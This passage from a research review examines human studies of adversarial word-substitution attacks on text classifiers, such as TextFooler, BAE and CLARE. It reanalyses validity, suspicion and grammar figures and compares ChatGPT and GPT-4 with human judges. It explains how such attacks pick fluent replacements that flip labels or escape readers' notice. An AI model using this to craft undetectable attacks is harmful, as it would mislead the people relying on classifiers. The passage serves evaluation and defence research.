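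This difference doesn't directly give the share of texts whose meaning changed. Suppose the attacks reverse the sentiment in a share r of the texts, and readers misjudge the sentiment of any text 11.22% of the time. Then:

share labelled wrongly = 11.22% + r × (1 − 2 × 0.1122)

Setting this equal to 28.14% gives an r of about 22%. The attacks might instead have made some texts so unclear that readers could only guess, choosing the wrong label half the time. In that case, about 44% of the texts would have to be that unclear. The survey's overall figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

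In the suspicion test, readers correctly identified 60.33% of the altered texts and 78.57% of the unaltered ones. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be 69.5%, almost the same as the 69.2% in the earlier ten-person study of TextFooler alone.

Readers of ordinary reviews would probably be less suspicious than the study's participants, because the researchers explained at the start what computer-altered text was and asked about grammar and clarity just before asking about alteration. This may have raised suspicion of unaltered texts too, so the gap between 60.33% and 21.43% is more informative than either figure alone.

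Readers were much more likely to suspect altered texts they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they gave the lowest clarity rating, but only 25.5% of those they gave the highest, which is close to the 21.43% for unaltered texts as a whole. However, the same person judged both clarity and suspicion within a minute or so, and someone who has already decided that a text is odd may rate it as less clear.

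Readers with professional English proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for readers with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy among the professional group. Without the rates for unaltered texts, the difference could equally mean that this group was more likely to suspect any text.

### Finding the altered words

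Readers who didn't know how many words had changed found 45.28% of the altered words in texts they had already judged to be computer-altered. The paper summarises this as humans detecting almost half of the altered words, but that leaves out the altered texts readers didn't identify. If those texts had about as many changes, readers found roughly 27% of all the altered words (60.33% × 45.28%). The true figure could be a little higher, because readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes.

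When readers knew how many words had been changed, they found 52.38% of the changes. They had to answer for every text in this part, so some of their correct answers could have been guesses. If an attack has changed a quarter of the words, picking the right number of words at random will find a quarter of the changes on average. Judging from the published distribution of texts, random picking would have found roughly 23% of the changes in the survey, so readers clearly did better than chance. A guesser who ignored words like "the", which most attacks leave alone, would find somewhat more than 23%.

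Readers could suspect a BERT-Attack text without knowing which words had been changed. They judged 63.9% of its texts to be computer-altered but found only 30.3% of the changed words in those texts, the lowest rate of any attack.

Readers were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of changed words, and found them less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. The number of changes had no detectable effect on validity, which is plausible because a single swap can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while ten swaps among nouns may leave it intact.

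The overall suspicion rate describes a deliberately even spread of texts, and an attack's ordinary output would probably arouse less suspicion. In 27% of the judgements, the attack had changed between 35% and 40% of the text's words, far more than most attacks usually need. In the earlier CLARE experiments on news articles, for example, the average was 6.1%.

### How a fluent word can reverse the meaning

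The attacks differed much more in validity than in suspiciousness. The last column gives readers' average rating, from 1 to 4, of how well the altered text preserved the original's meaning.

| Attack | Source of replacements or search method | Valid | Suspicious | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
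| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model, original word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | Thesaurus | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Synonym embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

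Readers' labels for texts from BAE and CLARE matched the original labels barely more often than chance, although these texts were among the less suspicious. Readers found TextFooler's texts more suspicious but nearly always gave them the original label. The 30.5-point difference in validity between BAE and TextFooler is far too large to be due to chance. Their 10.9-point difference in suspiciousness is only just larger than chance could produce with about 200 judgements each, and the 5.6-point difference between CLARE and TextFooler is well within that range.

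A fluent replacement can change a sentence's correct label. Suppose an attack hides "good" in "The food was good" and uses a masked language model to fill the gap. The model might produce "great", "cold" and "terrible", all of which fit the sentence. The attack then tries each word on the victim model. "Great" leaves the prediction positive, while "terrible" makes it negative, so the attack keeps "terrible" and records a success. But the search picked "terrible" because it reverses the sentiment, and the victim model classified the new sentence correctly. The success rate then partly measures how often the attack produces a review with the opposite sentiment, which isn't a weakness in the classifier.

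Filters should remove such replacements but often don't. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) reports that a large share of the words substituted by four common methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and that the usual checks on meaning and grammar are far from sufficient to detect them. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, which may help. Its texts were more often valid than BAE's, though also more suspicious.

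The earlier formula implies that BAE and CLARE reversed the sentiment in about 43% of their texts and TextFooler in about 4%, which gives a rough idea of how much the attacks' success rates should shrink. If unclear wording alone explained the results for BAE and CLARE, readers would have had to guess on about 86% of those two attacks' texts. That is hard to believe for CLARE, whose texts received the second-highest clarity rating of the nine attacks.

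Validity and suspiciousness are only weakly correlated across the nine attacks (about 0.09), so the trade-off between natural wording and preserved labels suggested by BAE and TextFooler doesn't hold in general. Readers found FGA's texts the least suspicious and still labelled 84.2% of them correctly, though FGA had an advantage because its settings cap its changes at 20% of the words. PSO did badly on both measures. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that no attack was best on every criterion.

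Many applications need texts that are both valid and unsuspicious, but the separate percentages give only a range for the share that are both. That share could be anywhere from 24.4% to 38.5% for TextFooler, and from 4.8% to 49.4% for BAE, depending on whether BAE's natural texts are mostly the ones with reversed sentiment. Each reader answered both questions about the same text, so the released answers should give the exact share.

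A text can also keep its label while losing much of its meaning. Readers labelled 86.8% of Kuleshov's texts correctly but gave them an average of only 2.09 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. A restaurant review might still be clearly negative after an attack has changed the writer's complaint, and it could still be a fair test for a sentiment classifier.

### Other readers ranked the attacks differently

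Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, had three English teachers rate altered news titles from AG News. The teachers rated BAE highest for both fluency (3.01 out of 5) and preserving the meaning (3.02), while TextFooler scored 2.17 and 1.88. In the survey, by contrast, TextFooler preserved the meaning much better than BAE.

The task may explain part of this. Replacing one adjective with its opposite can flip the sentiment of a film review, but it will rarely turn a sports story into a business story, so antonyms are less useful for attacking a topic classifier. BAE may also have changed fewer words in the news titles, since Chiang and Lee sampled successful attacks at random without balancing them by the number of changes.

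In the survey, readers suspected TextFooler more often than BAE, but Tonni and colleagues found the reverse. Their crowd workers rated original and altered film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). BAE averaged 2.68, TextFooler 2.24 and the originals 2.05. Tonni and colleagues say they aren't sure why the order differs. The survey's even sampling could be one reason, because a third of its TextFooler judgements were of texts with 35% to 40% of the words changed.

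The cut-off for suspicion also changes how alarming such ratings look. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, the crowd workers suspected 27% of altered texts and 17% of originals. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second method comes closer to the survey's 60.33%, but it also flags most of the originals. The gap between altered and original texts is 10 points either way, compared with 39 in the survey, so these workers were much worse at telling them apart.

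Individual readers often disagreed. Of 315 sentences that three workers rated, only 43 received the same score from all three. Three native speakers from outside the project disagreed about as much on a smaller sample, so carelessness among the crowd workers is probably not the main cause. Unaltered writing can also seem odd. In the data from the ten-person study, five judges thought a computer had altered a genuine line about a tearjerker "told with a heavy irish brogue".

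Tonni and colleagues also compared the suspicion scores with eleven automatic measures of similarity between the altered text and its original. The strongest correlation was −0.138, so a high similarity score is almost no evidence that an altered text will escape suspicion.

They had some success with a program trained on the human ratings to predict suspicion. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.515. When they used it to restrict TextFooler, people judged the new version more human-looking in 18 of 23 pairs. They had chosen texts with high predicted suspicion, which left the most room for improvement.

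### Do grammar errors raise suspicion?

LanguageTool, the rule-based grammar checker, found errors in 17.7% of the survey's altered texts. Readers who saw both versions said the alteration had introduced errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that automated checks can't replace people.

The two figures measure slightly different things, but that difference should have made LanguageTool's figure the higher one, because it counted texts with any error, including errors already in the original. Readers may have judged grammar more broadly than LanguageTool's rules cover. In an example from Tonni and colleagues, TextFooler changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power". A person sees at once that this is ungrammatical, but a checker can detect it only if it has a rule that covers it.

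The survey also reports that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious. Readers judged 44.6% of texts to be computer-altered when they saw grammar errors, and 73.0% when they saw none. The authors call this surprising.

A mix-up in the meaning of "Yes" and "No" could explain this result. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" meant the text was grammatical. If the "Yes", "No" and "Not sure" columns in the paper's table are answers to that question, readers suspected 44.6% of the texts they judged grammatical and 73.0% of those they judged ungrammatical, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion and much less surprising.

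Two other odd results would make sense under this reading:

- CLARE has the highest share of texts with errors when readers saw the text alone (53.8%), but the lowest share with added errors when they saw both versions (16.4%). BERT-Attack has the lowest share on the first measure (23.7%) and the highest on the second (55.4%). Across the nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.91. Readers saw different texts in the two parts, but such a strong reversal would be strange if both columns counted errors. It would be expected if the first column counted texts that *respect* the rules.
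- The paper reports that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more. If the readers' figure is really the share of grammatical texts, the two results agree.

None of this proves that the paper reversed the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues repeat the same percentages and column names in their slides, so the slides don't settle the question. A recount of the survey answers, which Dyrmishi (2023) published, could settle it. Until someone reports one, the survey is not good evidence that readers ignore grammar errors, and the figures fit the opposite conclusion better.

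### Language models as judges

Chiang and Lee paid a teacher $140 to rate 200 stories, while a language model did the same work for less than $5. They also tested the early 2023 version of ChatGPT on the altered news titles. They gave it essentially the same instructions as they gave the teachers and used 100 pairs of original and altered titles for each attack.

| Texts | Fluency: teachers | Fluency: ChatGPT | Meaning: teachers | Meaning: ChatGPT |
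|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

The 5.00 comes from a check in which ChatGPT compared each title with an identical copy. ChatGPT agreed with the teachers that the originals were more fluent than the altered titles and that BAE was the best of the three attacks. Chiang and Lee conclude that ChatGPT can rank such texts much as most human experts do.

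ChatGPT was more lenient with some attacks than with others. It rated BAE's fluency 0.70 points higher than the teachers did, but TextFooler's slightly lower. The teachers rated BAE's titles 1.54 points less fluent than the originals, while ChatGPT rated them only 0.61 points less fluent. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would therefore underestimate the damage most for BAE, whose words came from another language model.

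A model and human raters can also agree on average but disagree about individual texts. Chiang and Lee didn't report text-by-text agreement for the attacks, but they did for stories, using a related model, text-davinci-003. The rank correlation between its ratings and the teachers' was only 0.12 to 0.14 for grammar and 0.38 to 0.43 for relevance to the prompt. A judge with correlations as low as those for grammar could help compare two attacks across hundreds of texts, but it would be poor at deciding which texts to keep.

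Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score suspicion from 1 to 5 and found that it was better at detecting attacks than at predicting what people would suspect. It gave a genuine review a 4 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration". It gave a 1 to a TextFooler sentence about a "frighteningly plaintive" assembly of imagery, in which "plaintive" had replaced "evocative".

More recent results on meaning are encouraging. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on attacks that try to make language models hallucinate, compared an automated judge with two people on 150 examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same thing, the judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The two people's kappa with each other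 was 0.634, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This result covers only meaning, not naturalness.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025), a study of adversarial code, found that GPT-4's ratings of naturalness were consistent with those of human programmers for every combination of attacks, with p-values below 0.05. This indicates that the agreement was unlikely to be chance, but not how strong it was. Programmers may also have clearer conventions for naming variables than readers have for wording film reviews.

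A language model that agrees with human judges on ordinary text may still misjudge damaged text. *YESciEval* (2025), a study of answers to scientific questions, found that the scores of a small model, Llama 8B, generally matched human judgement on unaltered answers. When the researchers broke the syntax, the model scored the answers too highly, whether the damage was subtle or extreme. Anyone using a language model to judge attacks therefore needs to check it on altered texts, separately for each kind of attack.

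Another risk is circularity, when language models both write and rate the attacks. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people and GPT-4 both rated its substitutions higher than those of older methods. The human ratings matter more, since GPT-4 might prefer wording that another language model would choose.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) instead relied on two linguists, because automatic measures of meaning had agreed poorly with human judgments in an earlier evaluation. The linguists saw an original text with two altered versions, and chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. Highlighting on the changed words made a reversed meaning easy to catch, but it also meant the test couldn't show whether an unsuspecting reader would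 have noticed anything odd.
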